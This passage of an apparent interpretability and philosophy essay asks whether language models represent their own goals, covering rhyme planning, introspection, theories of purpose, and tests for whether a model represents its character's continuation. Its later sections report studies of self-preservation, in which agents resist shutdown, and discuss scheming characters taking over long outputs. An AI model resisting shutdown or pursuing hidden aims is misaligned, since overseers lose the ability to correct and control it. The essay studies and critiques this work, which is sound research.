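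The experiment also shows that a model's reports of its intentions can be wrong. Lindsey had inserted the word, so the planted representation did not help produce it, yet the model claimed to have meant it. Lindsey warns that such introspective abilities are highly unreliable.

A variation could show whether models distinguish what they expect from what they intend. The user could announce that they will replace the model's reply with "bread", giving the model good reason to expect the word but no reason to intend it. If the model still said it had not intended the word, and researchers confirmed that it had represented "bread" in advance, the model would be using something more specific than expectation to judge what it had intended.

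### Whose aim would it be?

Suppose a network writes a scene in which a con artist tries to get a widow's savings and the widow tries to keep them. To write both parts well, the network has to represent both goals, each of which shapes one character's lines. The network can hardly be trying to bring about both outcomes, so it must be representing at least one character's goal without sharing it.

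According to Marks and colleagues, the Assistant is the character writing the poem, and the network predicts what the Assistant would write. The representation of "rabbit" could likewise be the network's forecast of the Assistant's aim. The text would then lead to "rabbit" because the character wants it there, but the network would abandon the forecast as soon as the evidence suggested that a different character was writing or that the Assistant had changed its mind.

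It makes no difference to someone reading the next few words whether the con artist's goal belongs to the character or to the network, but it should when someone else speaks. A character's aim should mainly shape that character's words, while an aim of the network's own could also affect the narration and other speakers' lines. If the widow and a passing police officer both kept making mistakes that helped the con artist, something besides the con artist's goal would be influencing the text. Even then, the network might be imitating an author who wants a sad ending, in which case the aim would still belong to a character rather than to the network.

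Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, find that models detect concepts researchers have planted in the network best when writing as the assistant persona they acquired in later training. Lindsey likewise found that models with only pretraining did no better than chance at this task overall. Since the ability to report a planted concept belongs mostly to the trained Assistant character, a claim such as "I meant to say bread" doesn't establish that the network has aims of its own.

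### Making the expected ending unlikely

To create the mismatch that would show the direction of fit, researchers could insert a phrase after the newline that makes "rabbit" unlikely but not impossible. Suppose the phrase has probability 0.01 in a line heading for "rabbit" and 0.10 in a line heading for "habit". A forecaster that began at 0.6 should lower "rabbit" to

0.6 × 0.01 / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 0.13

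About 13% of the model's lines should then end in "rabbit". If the model is aiming at that word, it should find wording that leads back to it, and far more than 13% of the lines should end that way.

Calculating the figure in advance is important because a good forecast also persists after small surprises. Researchers could estimate the two probabilities by strengthening the features for one ending at a time and measuring how likely the model then is to produce the phrase. They would also have to look for the revision after the inserted phrase, since the activations at the newline don't change once computed.

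The existing rhyme experiments don't provide this test. Words injected into Haiku often survived a broken rhyme, but the injections were so strong that even a forecast could not have weakened normally.

Lindsey's results suggest that the inserted phrase should be one the model might plausibly have written. If the model recognises the phrase as someone else's, the phrase is no evidence of where the line was going, and even a model that only forecasts has no reason to revise its estimate. Researchers could ask the model afterwards whether the phrase was an accident, and compare the cases where it accepts the phrase as its own with those where it doesn't.

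A more serious problem is that determined people also find new routes to their goals. A network that is good at predicting a stubborn poet will keep "rabbit" in place and find another way to end on it, just as if the aim were its own. Researchers could check for this by changing the description of the poet. In one prompt, the poet has promised to end on "rabbit", and in another the poet takes whatever rhyme comes along. If "rabbit" is a forecast, it should persist in the first case and give way in the second. If it persisted equally in both, the poet's character would not explain the persistence.

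The same inserted phrase could also help compare reading with writing. In one version the model writes the rest of the line, and in the other it reads the rest as a user supplies it one word at a time. Both versions would have the same description of the poet and the same words up to the end of the phrase. If the representation of "rabbit" weakens by the same amount in both, it is probably a forecast. If it fades when the model reads but persists when the model writes, it has the direction of fit of an aim, at least for the character who is writing.

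## Can a system pursue a goal that it nowhere represents?

A system can reliably reach an outcome, and correct for disturbances on the way, without representing that outcome anywhere. So a missing representation doesn't show that a system has no goal, unless we define a goal as a represented outcome. It does suggest that the system will adapt poorly when its usual methods stop working. Even this weaker conclusion depends on having tools that would find a representation if there were one.

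### A chess program and its queen

The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard a chess programmer criticise a rival's program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing the program's queen around the board. Yet Dennett reports that nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

Cummins's *Inexplicit Information* (1986) quotes this story and points out that a program can construct a goal while it runs, even if the goal appears nowhere in its code. For example, a rule might make the program bring out its highest-rated piece in certain positions, and early in the game that piece is the queen. The same caution applies to neural networks, where a target might appear in the activations but not in the weights.

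Cummins then supposes that the program never constructs such a goal, and describes three ways in which its queen could still come out early:

- The program considers low-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well. Because its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it soon gets to the queen.
- The program fights for the centre of the board with weak tactics. Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights.
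- The program executes an instruction to move the queen early, but doesn't represent the instruction to itself. A rubber band likewise stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching.

These mechanisms lead to different predictions. Against opponents who play differently, the program with weak tactics might not bring its queen out, while the program with the instruction still would. Cummins says that when weak tactics are the cause, the goal really belongs to the opponents.

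The story shows that we can predict a program's behaviour by attributing a goal to it, even if nothing in the program represents that goal. But it is less clear that moving the queen early is a goal at all, because nothing in the story suggests that the program would work around obstacles to do it.

### The governor of a steam engine

James Watt's centrifugal governor is a better example because it corrects for disturbances. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

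The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the governor works without representations and that minds might do the same. Bechtel (1998) sets out his reasons in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. The arm angle doesn't correlate properly with the engine's speed, because it lags whenever the speed changes. The arm angle and the engine's speed also continuously determine each other, and van Gelder considered this relationship too complex for the notion of representation to capture.

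Bechtel replies that the arm angle does represent the engine's speed. Watt added the arms because the flywheel's speed could not move the valve directly, and the arms put the speed into a form the valve mechanism could use. The lag means only that the representation is slightly out of date, and one thing can stand in for another while also affecting it. Tonneau suggests that the two philosophers probably disagree because they mean different things by "representation".

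Even if Bechtel is right, the arms represent the engine's current speed and not the speed it should have. In an idealised governor with arms of length *L*, the angle θ between the arms and the spindle depends on the spindle's speed of rotation ω and on gravity *g*:

cos θ = *g* / (*L*ω²)

With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44° at 50 turns a minute and 54° at 55. No term in the formula stands for a desired speed. The engine settles at the speed that lets in just enough steam for its load, so it runs a little slower under a heavier load.

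Van Gelder contrasted the governor with an imaginary computer-controlled one that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed and adjusts the valve until the two match. That device represents its target, and it would return to the same speed under the heavier load. The two devices do nearly the same job, but an observer could tell them apart by changing the load.

Adjusting the linkage between the arms and the valve changes the speed that the engine keeps, but this is not enough to show that the linkage represents the desired speed. Reshaping a bowl also changes where a marble comes to rest in it. If every part that fixes an end point counted as a representation of it, the bowl would represent the marble's resting place.

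### Two theories of purpose and a marble

Whether the governor has a goal depends on which theory of purpose we accept. In the mid-twentieth century, Ernest Nagel and other philosophers tried to define purpose by behaviour. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) explains the two properties they relied on. A system is plastic if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon chasing its prey is both, and so is the governor. Flint's definition of an optimizing system is similar.

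But a marble in a bowl is also both, like Flint's ball in a valley. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes how Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces, apart from any connection the system itself creates. If someone disconnects a governor from its engine, any arm angle is compatible with any engine speed, so the connection comes from the machine and not from a law of nature.

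Bedau replies that the marble still passes, because its return depends on the bowl as well as on gravity. If the bowl shatters, nothing brings the marble back. Extra complexity doesn't help either. A pendulum with a steel weight above a magnet has two independent restoring forces, but it has no more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum.

Two other philosophers, Andrew Woodfield and Frederick Adams, argued, roughly, that a goal-directed system also needs an internal state that represents the goal and helps guide behaviour towards it. Wiegman (2020), in *Emotional Actions Without Goals*, similarly defines a goal as a unified representation that determines how to select behaviour and what would count as success. This excludes the marble, and also the governor if its arms represent only the current speed.

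Requiring a representation helps explain goals that a system never reaches. Tugby discusses a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its behaviour fits the goal of catching a mouse, but also that of catching a bird. If the cat represents a mouse, that settles which goal it has. Supporters of the behavioural theory can instead appeal to what the cat would do if a mouse appeared. Tugby thinks that the obvious ways of turning this into a definition either have counterexamples or become empty, and suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property that we can't define in simpler terms.

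Bedau answers that the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom benefits nobody. If an animal kept its balance with an organ that worked like a marble in a bowl, the organ would be part of a goal-directed system, even though it would move just as the marble does.

| What the theory requires | Marble in a bowl | Engine with a governor |
|---|---|---|
| Plasticity and persistence | Has a goal | Has a goal |
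| Nagel's extra condition | No goal, though Bedau disputes this | Has a goal |
| A representation of the goal (Woodfield and Adams) | No goal | No goal, if the arms represent only the current speed |
| A benefit to someone (Bedau) | No goal, unless someone uses it | Has a goal |

Some attractors may also be goals. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as temporary attractors in an organism's interaction with its surroundings. They also require the organism to begin an action in relation to the goal, adjust it along the way, and end it appropriately, for example by recognising success or giving up. The marble would presumably still fail these requirements, because it doesn't begin its own roll or respond to arriving.

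### Goals and habits

Psychologists have a way to tell whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome or only from habit. The test, called outcome devaluation, is closely associated with Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. A typical version has three stages:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, researchers make the food unattractive, for instance by making the rat ill after it eats some.
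3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers any food.

If the rat now presses less than rats whose food kept its value, it must be using what it knows about the food, because pressing the lever has never brought it food it disliked. If it presses just as much, the lever and the surroundings are triggering a habit. In the classic experiments, rats pressed less after moderate training but often kept pressing after long training.

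A habit can continue after it stops serving its purpose. Until the food loses its value, a rat that presses a lever out of habit looks just as purposeful as one that presses to get the food. If researchers searched the first rat's brain for a representation of the food that controlled its pressing, they would correctly find none, and they could predict that it would keep pressing after the food lost its value.

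Some of GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour on the grid looks like a habit, because it sometimes fetched the key even after Arghal and colleagues had removed the door. But in those runs it may not have detected that the door was gone.

A devaluation test could also help with a model that was rewarded during reinforcement learning for ending lines in "rabbit" and now writes "like" more often. Suppose we tell the model in a new prompt that "rabbit" is no longer wanted. If the model was choosing "like" to reach "rabbit", it should use "like" about as often as the original model does with the same prompt. If "like" has become a habit, the model may keep writing it too often and end the line with a different animal.

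### A goal made of many small rules

A network could also pursue a goal through many rules, none of which represents that goal. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, Carlsmith contrasts two ways a model might be organised. In a clean system, the goal is separate from the knowledge and reasoning that serve it, so changing the goal redirects both. In a messy system, behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations trigger, and it is hard to say which parts are goals, beliefs or skills.

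Carlsmith links messy systems to what philosophers call "sphexish" behaviour, after a genus of digger wasps. Such behaviour seems purposeful but depends on brittle rules that stop serving the apparent goal when circumstances change slightly. Carlsmith thinks this is a matter of degree and places humans somewhere in the middle. People can plan how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also sometimes take a cookie only because they walked past the jar.

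Explicit reasoning works better in varied environments, while local rules work better when a system must act quickly in a narrow range of situations. Carlsmith gives the example of a bond trader whose rules of thumb work better than reasoning about every trade, but would fail in the cryptocurrency market.

Cummins makes a similar distinction between an expert and a novice who repair appliances. The expert follows the rule "if it doesn't start, check whether it is plugged in". The novice wants to start the appliance, remembers that an unplugged one won't start, and works out that checking the plug would help. Both check the plug, but only the novice uses the goal to choose that step. Cummins expects the novice to be slower and the two to make different kinds of mistakes. Someone who followed the rule blindly, for example, might look for a plug on a battery-powered torch.

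In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) applies this idea to the search for features in neural networks. The essay borrows Dennett's notion of tacit representation, in which a system behaves as if it knew something although no separate part of it represents that knowledge. For example, a chess network may represent the board without containing a feature for how knights move. Some process must eventually produce a move without using another representation, or explaining the move would require an endless series of them.

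The essay also observes that many animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their evolutionary fitness, although they do so through many separate behaviours and needn't represent fitness anywhere. The chess system AlphaZero is a less convincing example. It may choose a move because a deep search favoured it, without any feature that represents this reason, but the goal is still represented because the search explicitly compares positions by their expected results.

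Carlsmith notes that a messy system can still be dangerous, as humans are. But scheming may need cleaner goals, because a scheming model would have to behave well only while that served a hidden aim, and stop when an opportunity came. Fixed habits would make this difficult. Good evidence that a model has no represented aim would therefore be more reassuring about scheming than about harmful behaviour in general.

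### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither behaviour nor internal activity provides an objective measure of goals. If a mouse runs through a maze to some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behaviour may fit all three. Examining its brain may not identify the goal either, because a mouse that searches for something yellow can reach the cheese without representing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research in which mice kept track of their progress through a task, and take this to show that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

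To test internal probes, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A network's weights completely determine what it does, and networks trained on different tasks would presumably give different answers to some inputs. The weights therefore probably contained the information, and the classifier failed to extract it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifier's limitations could explain the result, but they mainly attribute it to the variety of weights that can achieve the same goal. That variety would make goals hard to find, but it wouldn't mean they were absent. Sorting data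 points is also very different from pursuing a goal, and the probe examined only weights, whereas the three-part test looks at activations while a network is working.

The best reply to the broader argument is that researchers can choose how to describe a possible goal and then test whether the system's behavior fits that description. To find out whether the mouse is pursuing cheese or anything yellow, they can put a yellow block in the maze. Mini and colleagues similarly moved the cheese away from the top-right corner and found that both influenced where the mouse went. Each test leaves some finer distinctions unresolved, such as which kinds of cheese the mouse would pursue, but many of these don't affect the prediction that researchers need.

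Bedau also rejects the idea that a system has a goal only if someone takes an interest in its end state. Undiscovered organisms have goals that interest nobody, and taking an interest in where a marble ends up doesn't give the marble a goal. This only partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard, who claim that a measurement shows how well a system fits the researchers' model of it. They accept that such measurements can be useful, but they propose watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents. That could reveal dangerous behaviour without a definition of goals, but it would not distinguish mechanisms that produce identical behaviour in every simulation.

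### What a null result proves

When researchers look for a represented target and find nothing, the value of that result depends on how often their method finds targets that do exist. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a represented target, and the method never reports one that isn't there. If the method finds a fraction *s* of real targets, the chance that the model has one after a null result is

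(1 − *s*) / (2 − *s*)

| Share of real targets the method finds | Chance of a target after a null result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 0% | 50% |

This share is unknown for most methods, so it is unclear what Claude 3.5 Haiku did in the poems where Lindsey and colleagues found no planned-word features. Single-layer patching found no target in GPT-OSS-20B on the grid, even though the prompt stated one. If the method did equally badly on conversations, a null result would leave the chance of a target at 50%.

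Smith makes a related distinction between existence proofs and exhaustive guarantees. Researchers can show that a model represents something worrying by finding just one such representation. But to show that a model is safe by listing its features, they must assume that everything important has an explicit representation that people can understand, which Smith argues is probably false.

The calculation also applies only to targets that the system represents. Even a perfect method would find no target speed in the governor, and no representation of food that controls the behavior of the rat with a habit. After a null result, researchers should test what the system does when its routine no longer serves the apparent goal, for example by devaluing the outcome or blocking the usual route. If the system continues the routine anyway, a habit or an attractor is the more likely explanation.

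If the system instead finds suitable new steps in many unfamiliar situations, the null result is less trustworthy, because small rules could produce this flexibility only if there were a great many of them or they happened to suit the new situations. Suppose researchers found no represented ending in the conversations between two copies of Claude, but the copies kept finding new ways back to cosmic unity from tax returns, chess problems and plumbing. The researchers should then suspect that their tools had missed a representation of that ending.

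## Does any model represent its character's own continuation?

No study has yet shown that a language model represents its character's later presence in the text and chooses words that bring it about. The nearest evidence is that researchers can often predict from a model's activations how long it will go on writing, and can sometimes change that length by editing the activations. Researchers studying self-preservation have mostly looked at what models do when a scenario threatens them with shutdown, but a character can resist shutdown without aiming to stay in the text.

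### How a character could take over a long text

The hypothesis in *A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it* is that characters who are better at getting the model to write more characters like them will come to dominate long outputs. It depends on four assumptions:

1. The model can keep writing about very capable characters without the text getting worse.
2. The model's predictions differ from human writing in systematic ways, and these differences build up when it reads its own output.
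3. Some of the differences favour characters who pursue goals and understand how the text is produced.
4. Those characters influence the next words, which gives similar characters more weight later.

The second assumption is essential, because the essay accepts that an ideal predictor would not have this problem. Suppose such a predictor gives a 10% chance that the speaker is a schemer. A schemer would ask for a long monologue next with 50% probability, and anyone else with 10% probability, so the overall chance of the request is 14%. If the request comes, the chance that the speaker is a schemer rises to 36%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 6%. The average, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is still 10%, so any rise in some texts is balanced by a fall in others.

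A small bias would change this. If each new token multiplied the odds of a schemer by 1.01, the schemer's probability would rise from 1% to about 59% after 500 tokens. The network would not need to represent the schemer's future for this to happen.

But a bias could also correct itself. In the essay's example, a model mentions green objects slightly too often. Given that text, it could then predict less green, because the writer has used enough, or more, because the writer loves green. The essay's main reason to expect the second outcome for schemers is that selection tends to favour agents, since they act to ensure their own survival. It offers no measurement, and the closest it comes to an observation is an account of someone getting two characters from a Harry Potter fan novel to realise that a language machine was generating their world.

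The essay's author argues that training wouldn't remove such a bias because the model doesn't generate text during training, so nothing penalises the feedback loop. This is true of pretraining, but reinforcement learning uses the model's own output and could weaken or strengthen the loop. The author also doubts that pretraining alone would make a network output a strange token just because choosing it would make the prediction come true. So if something is steering the text, it is more likely to be a character than the network.

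Some commenters doubted that the effect would matter. One thought it plausible but expected people to build dangerous agents on purpose long before a character took over by accident. Another argued that a model with fixed weights and limited space for text would keep repeating its mistakes. The author replied that a capable character could keep notes, but also conceded that the process might stop by itself, because the model could assign a low probability to a human writing anything so clever.

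### Does a model represent how much text is left?

When the Assistant is the only speaker, that character stays in the text for as long as the answer lasts. A representation of how long the answer will be would therefore be close to what the narrow reading requires.

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict the length of a response from the model's activations on the prompt. The predictions followed the real lengths closely for four models tuned to follow instructions, and less closely for the untuned versions. When asked directly, most of the models could barely estimate the lengths of their own responses.

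Hanna and Ameisen object that such a probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, but their patching experiment tested only another of the probed attributes, the choice of an animal in a story, so it doesn't show whether the model uses information about length. A simpler explanation for the length result is that a request for an essay usually gets a longer answer than a request for a capital city, so a probe could predict length from the kind of request.

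The evidence is stronger for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted the length of this working before its first token, with correlations above 0.8 in several models (*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*). They then subtracted the average activations for easy maths questions from the average for hard ones. Adding a fraction of the resulting vector lengthened the working, and subtracting it shortened the working, while the final answer stayed about the same length.

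The vector therefore affects when the model stops thinking. But the researchers built it from differences in difficulty, so it may represent the difficulty of the question the model has already read. They also found that it works mainly by changing the score of the token that ends the thinking. A model that stops with probability 0.001 at each token will write 1,000 tokens on average, and 2,000 if that probability halves, without having to represent either length anywhere in the network.

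*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) supports this more cautious reading. On most of its tasks, probes on activations at the start of the reasoning predicted its total length poorly. In the two clear exceptions, the length of the reasoning depended on the length of the input, which was already available to the model. The probes did much worse when it depended on the path between two points in a network.

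Other researchers have looked for a model's position within its reasoning. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, trained a linear probe to predict progress *p* = *j*/*N*, where *j* is the number of tokens so far and *N* is the eventual total. If a model knows *p* and *j*, it can work out how many tokens are left:

remaining = *j* (1 − *p*) / *p*

At token 200, for example, progress of *p* = 0.2 means that 800 tokens remain. The probe worked on two models, and its estimate often dropped when a model rechecked its work by another method. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also finds that linear probes can recover progress, though considerably less well in long passages of reasoning.

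Adding the probe's direction to the activations shortened the thinking. On a question about seating eight people at a round table, one model wrote so many doubts about its method that it had not finished after 2,048 tokens. With the added vector, it reached the correct answer in 806 tokens. The text before the end also had fewer restarts and doubts, so the result looks relevant to the third part of the test.

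However, Eisenstadt and colleagues edited only the last layer, after the final attention step. Later positions received the changed words but not the changed activation, so the edit couldn't have replaced a target that the model was carrying forward. It may just have raised the probability of words that are common near the end of an argument, such as those that state a conclusion.

In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, Rufail, Huang and colleagues describe a signal that makes one full turn over the course of the reasoning. Speeding it up or slowing it down changed the length of the output, and disabling the attention heads most responsible for it made the output much longer. But replacing it with an artificial signal that turned at a constant speed made the reasoning collapse. They take this to mean that the same activations also carry information about numbers,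 so an edit may change more than the progress signal.

Hanna and Ameisen found features that similarly control stopping in verse. Strengthening these features, which mark the end of a line, made their models end the second line early, and reversing them after a finished line made the models continue far longer than usual. The features seem to represent that the line is ending now, which is a fact about the current position rather than a later state.

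None of these experiments separates how much text remains from how long a character remains in it. A scene with two speakers could have 800 tokens left while one speaker has only one more line. A representation of that character's continuation would have to distinguish this scene from one in which the same speaker talks until the end.

### Studies of self-preservation

*SurvAIval* (2026) defines self-preservation as behaviour by which an AI agent prevents, delays or reverses its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, and attributes the incentive to the agent's objective, not a survival instinct. The definition suits a safety test, since an agent that disables its off switch is dangerous whatever its reasons. However, the definition does not cover what the network represents.

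It also concerns survival in the situation that the text describes. A character who refuses shutdown could leave the text after one sentence, if the text ends there, while a character who accepts deletion could stay in it for a farewell speech of two thousand words.

Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, tried to change a small model's choice between letting a process stop and keeping it running. The model answered with a single letter, and Davaripour calculated which change in the activations would most affect the difference between the two letters' scores. In new scenarios, steering changed 2 of the 84 eligible answers. In both cases the model already accepted shutdown when the options came in the other order, so steering only made its answers consistent across the two orders.

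Davaripour says these choices don't imply a motive or a desire to survive. They also can't meet the third part of the test, because no words come between the edited activation and the answer.

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) uses a "self-preservation persona vector", a direction in the activations meant to represent that trait. Activations lay further along this direction when models under threat made risky choices than when they made safe ones. This is a correlation, and the measurement averages over the model's written response, so the vector could be detecting that the response is about survival, much as a gratitude feature would detect thanks.

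*Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (Altman, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal, the Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol, which is meant to distinguish an agent that values staying alive for its own sake from one that stays alive only to collect a reward. Altman built both kinds of agent for a 10 × 10 grid with a goal square and a shutdown trap, and recorded 100 steps of each run. A quantum Boltzmann machine, a separate statistical model that runs on ordinary hardware despite its name, turned these records into a score based on entropy. A reduced version of the protocol, which combines this score with three other measures and two filters against false alarms, perfectly separated 30 runs of one kind of agent from 30 runs of the other.

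The protocol scores an agent using only the record of what it saw, did and received, not its internal workings, so two agents with identical records would get identical scores. The perfect result therefore shows that the two kinds of agent behaved differently on this grid. It leaves open the problem Altman sets out to solve, which is that different aims can produce the same behaviour.

Altman's interpretation of the score is also doubtful. It treats the entropy as a measure of how strongly two halves of the machine's hidden units are coupled, but the energy formula has no term linking one hidden unit to another. So once the input is fixed, the halves are independent, and the entropy of one half measures only how random its own units are.

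Altman reports that the difference between the agents nearly vanished on a 50 × 50 grid and did not carry over to a simple corridor. The protocol misclassified agents that imitated the survival-seeking kind 40% to 75% of the time. Altman also gave the records as text to DistilGPT2, a small language model, and its average activations didn't distinguish the two kinds of agent. Even a positive result would not have shown how a model represents a character it is writing, because DistilGPT2 was only reading about the agents.

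The table applies the three-part test to the main findings.

| Finding | Does it encode a later state? | Does editing it change the outcome? | Does it shape the words in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length, Dong and colleagues | Perhaps, or only the kind of request | Not tested | Not tested |
| Length of reasoning, Sheng and colleagues | Perhaps, or only difficulty | Yes | Not shown, as it mainly changes the chance of stopping |
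| Progress, Eisenstadt and colleagues | Partly, as it implies an end point | Yes | The words change, but a general push could explain this |
| Shutdown choice, Davaripour | No, only the current answer | Rarely | There are no words in between |
| Persona vector, *Survive at All Costs* | No, it describes the response so far | Correlation only | Correlation only |
| Entropy score, Altman | No, it comes from outside the agent | Does not apply | Does not apply |

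### An experiment on conversations that drift

Researchers could test directly whether a model represents its character's continuation. They would need a model with public weights whose conversations with itself often settle into a stable persona, such as a mystic who speaks in verse whatever the subject. The persona has to be recognisable by its voice, because otherwise the experiment would measure the persistence of a topic.

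1. **Collect openings.** Stop many conversations at turn five, before the mystic appears. From each opening, sample 50 continuations and record how often the mystic is speaking at turn thirty. This estimates *h*(*x*), the chance of reaching the end state from that opening, with a standard error of at most 7 percentage points.
2. **Train a read-out.** Train a linear probe to predict this chance from the activations at turn five, and test it on new openings. Include pairs of openings that have the same tone but different chances of leading to the mystic, so that reading the tone is not enough.
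3. **Edit the activations.** Shift them along the probe's direction at turn five, or replace some of them with activations from the other opening in the pair. Then let the conversation continue without further edits. For comparison, make random edits of the same size and edits that change only the current tone.
4. **Measure the destination.** Count how often the mystic is speaking at turn thirty. If an edit lowers this from 60% to 40%, about 95 independent conversations in each condition would detect the drop four times out of five.
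5. **Measure the text in between.** Take turns six to ten from conversations in which the mystic has not yet appeared, and give them to the unedited model without the opening. If the earlier edit made these turns less likely to lead to the mystic, it changed the route as well as the end.
6. **Interrupt the conversation.** At turn ten, give one copy a task that calls for a different voice, such as filling in a tax form. Check whether the mystic returns more often than a good forecast would predict, and whether the edit at turn five prevents this.

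The experiment also needs a case with a known target. Researchers could secretly instruct one copy of the model to be speaking as a lighthouse keeper by turn thirty, then look for that target in the same way. If they can't find it, failing to find a target for the mystic is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

A repetition loop would serve as a negative control for the measurements, and a rhyming couplet as a positive control. In the loop, a probe should predict later words, and editing the earlier copies should change them, but the words in between should not shift to lead up to the change. If they appear to, the fifth step is too lenient. In the couplet, changing the planned rhyme at the line break should change both the last word and some of the wording before it. Gemma-3 27B would be a good choice because it has the best evidence for such a target among models with public weights.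 If the couplet shows no effect, the method is too weak to be of much use on a conversation of thirty turns.

If the controls behave as expected, the results for the mystic would have these meanings:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The probe fails, but finds the lighthouse keeper | The model probably has no represented ending at turn five |
| The probe works, but editing has no effect | The information is present but unused, as with the animal in the story |
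| Editing changes the ending, but the mystic does not return after the interruption | The activation tracks a drift that is already under way |
| The mystic returns about as often as a forecast predicts | The model represents a likely ending, with no sign of an aim |
| The mystic returns more often, by new routes, and editing prevents this | The model has a continuation target |

Even the last result would not show that the mystic is aiming to stay in the text, because the model might be aiming at a beautiful ending that happens to need a mystic. To separate these two possibilities, researchers could make the character's survival in the story conflict with its presence on the page.

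Suppose a sailor who narrates a story must leave a sinking ship in one of two boats. In the prompt, a sailor who takes the red boat lives, but someone else narrates the rest of the book. A sailor who takes the blue boat drowns and narrates the rest as a ghost. A sailor who wants to live should take the red boat, while a character aiming to stay in the text should take the blue one. If the researchers swap the colours, the sailor should choose the other colour.

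The model might also pick the ghost because it makes a better story. To check this, researchers could let the ship's captain decide where the sailor sits. If the captain also chooses the boat with the ghost, the model is probably picking the better story. If only the sailor chooses it, and editing the proposed target makes him choose the other boat, that would be good evidence that the model represents the character's own continuation and uses it to choose the character's actions.
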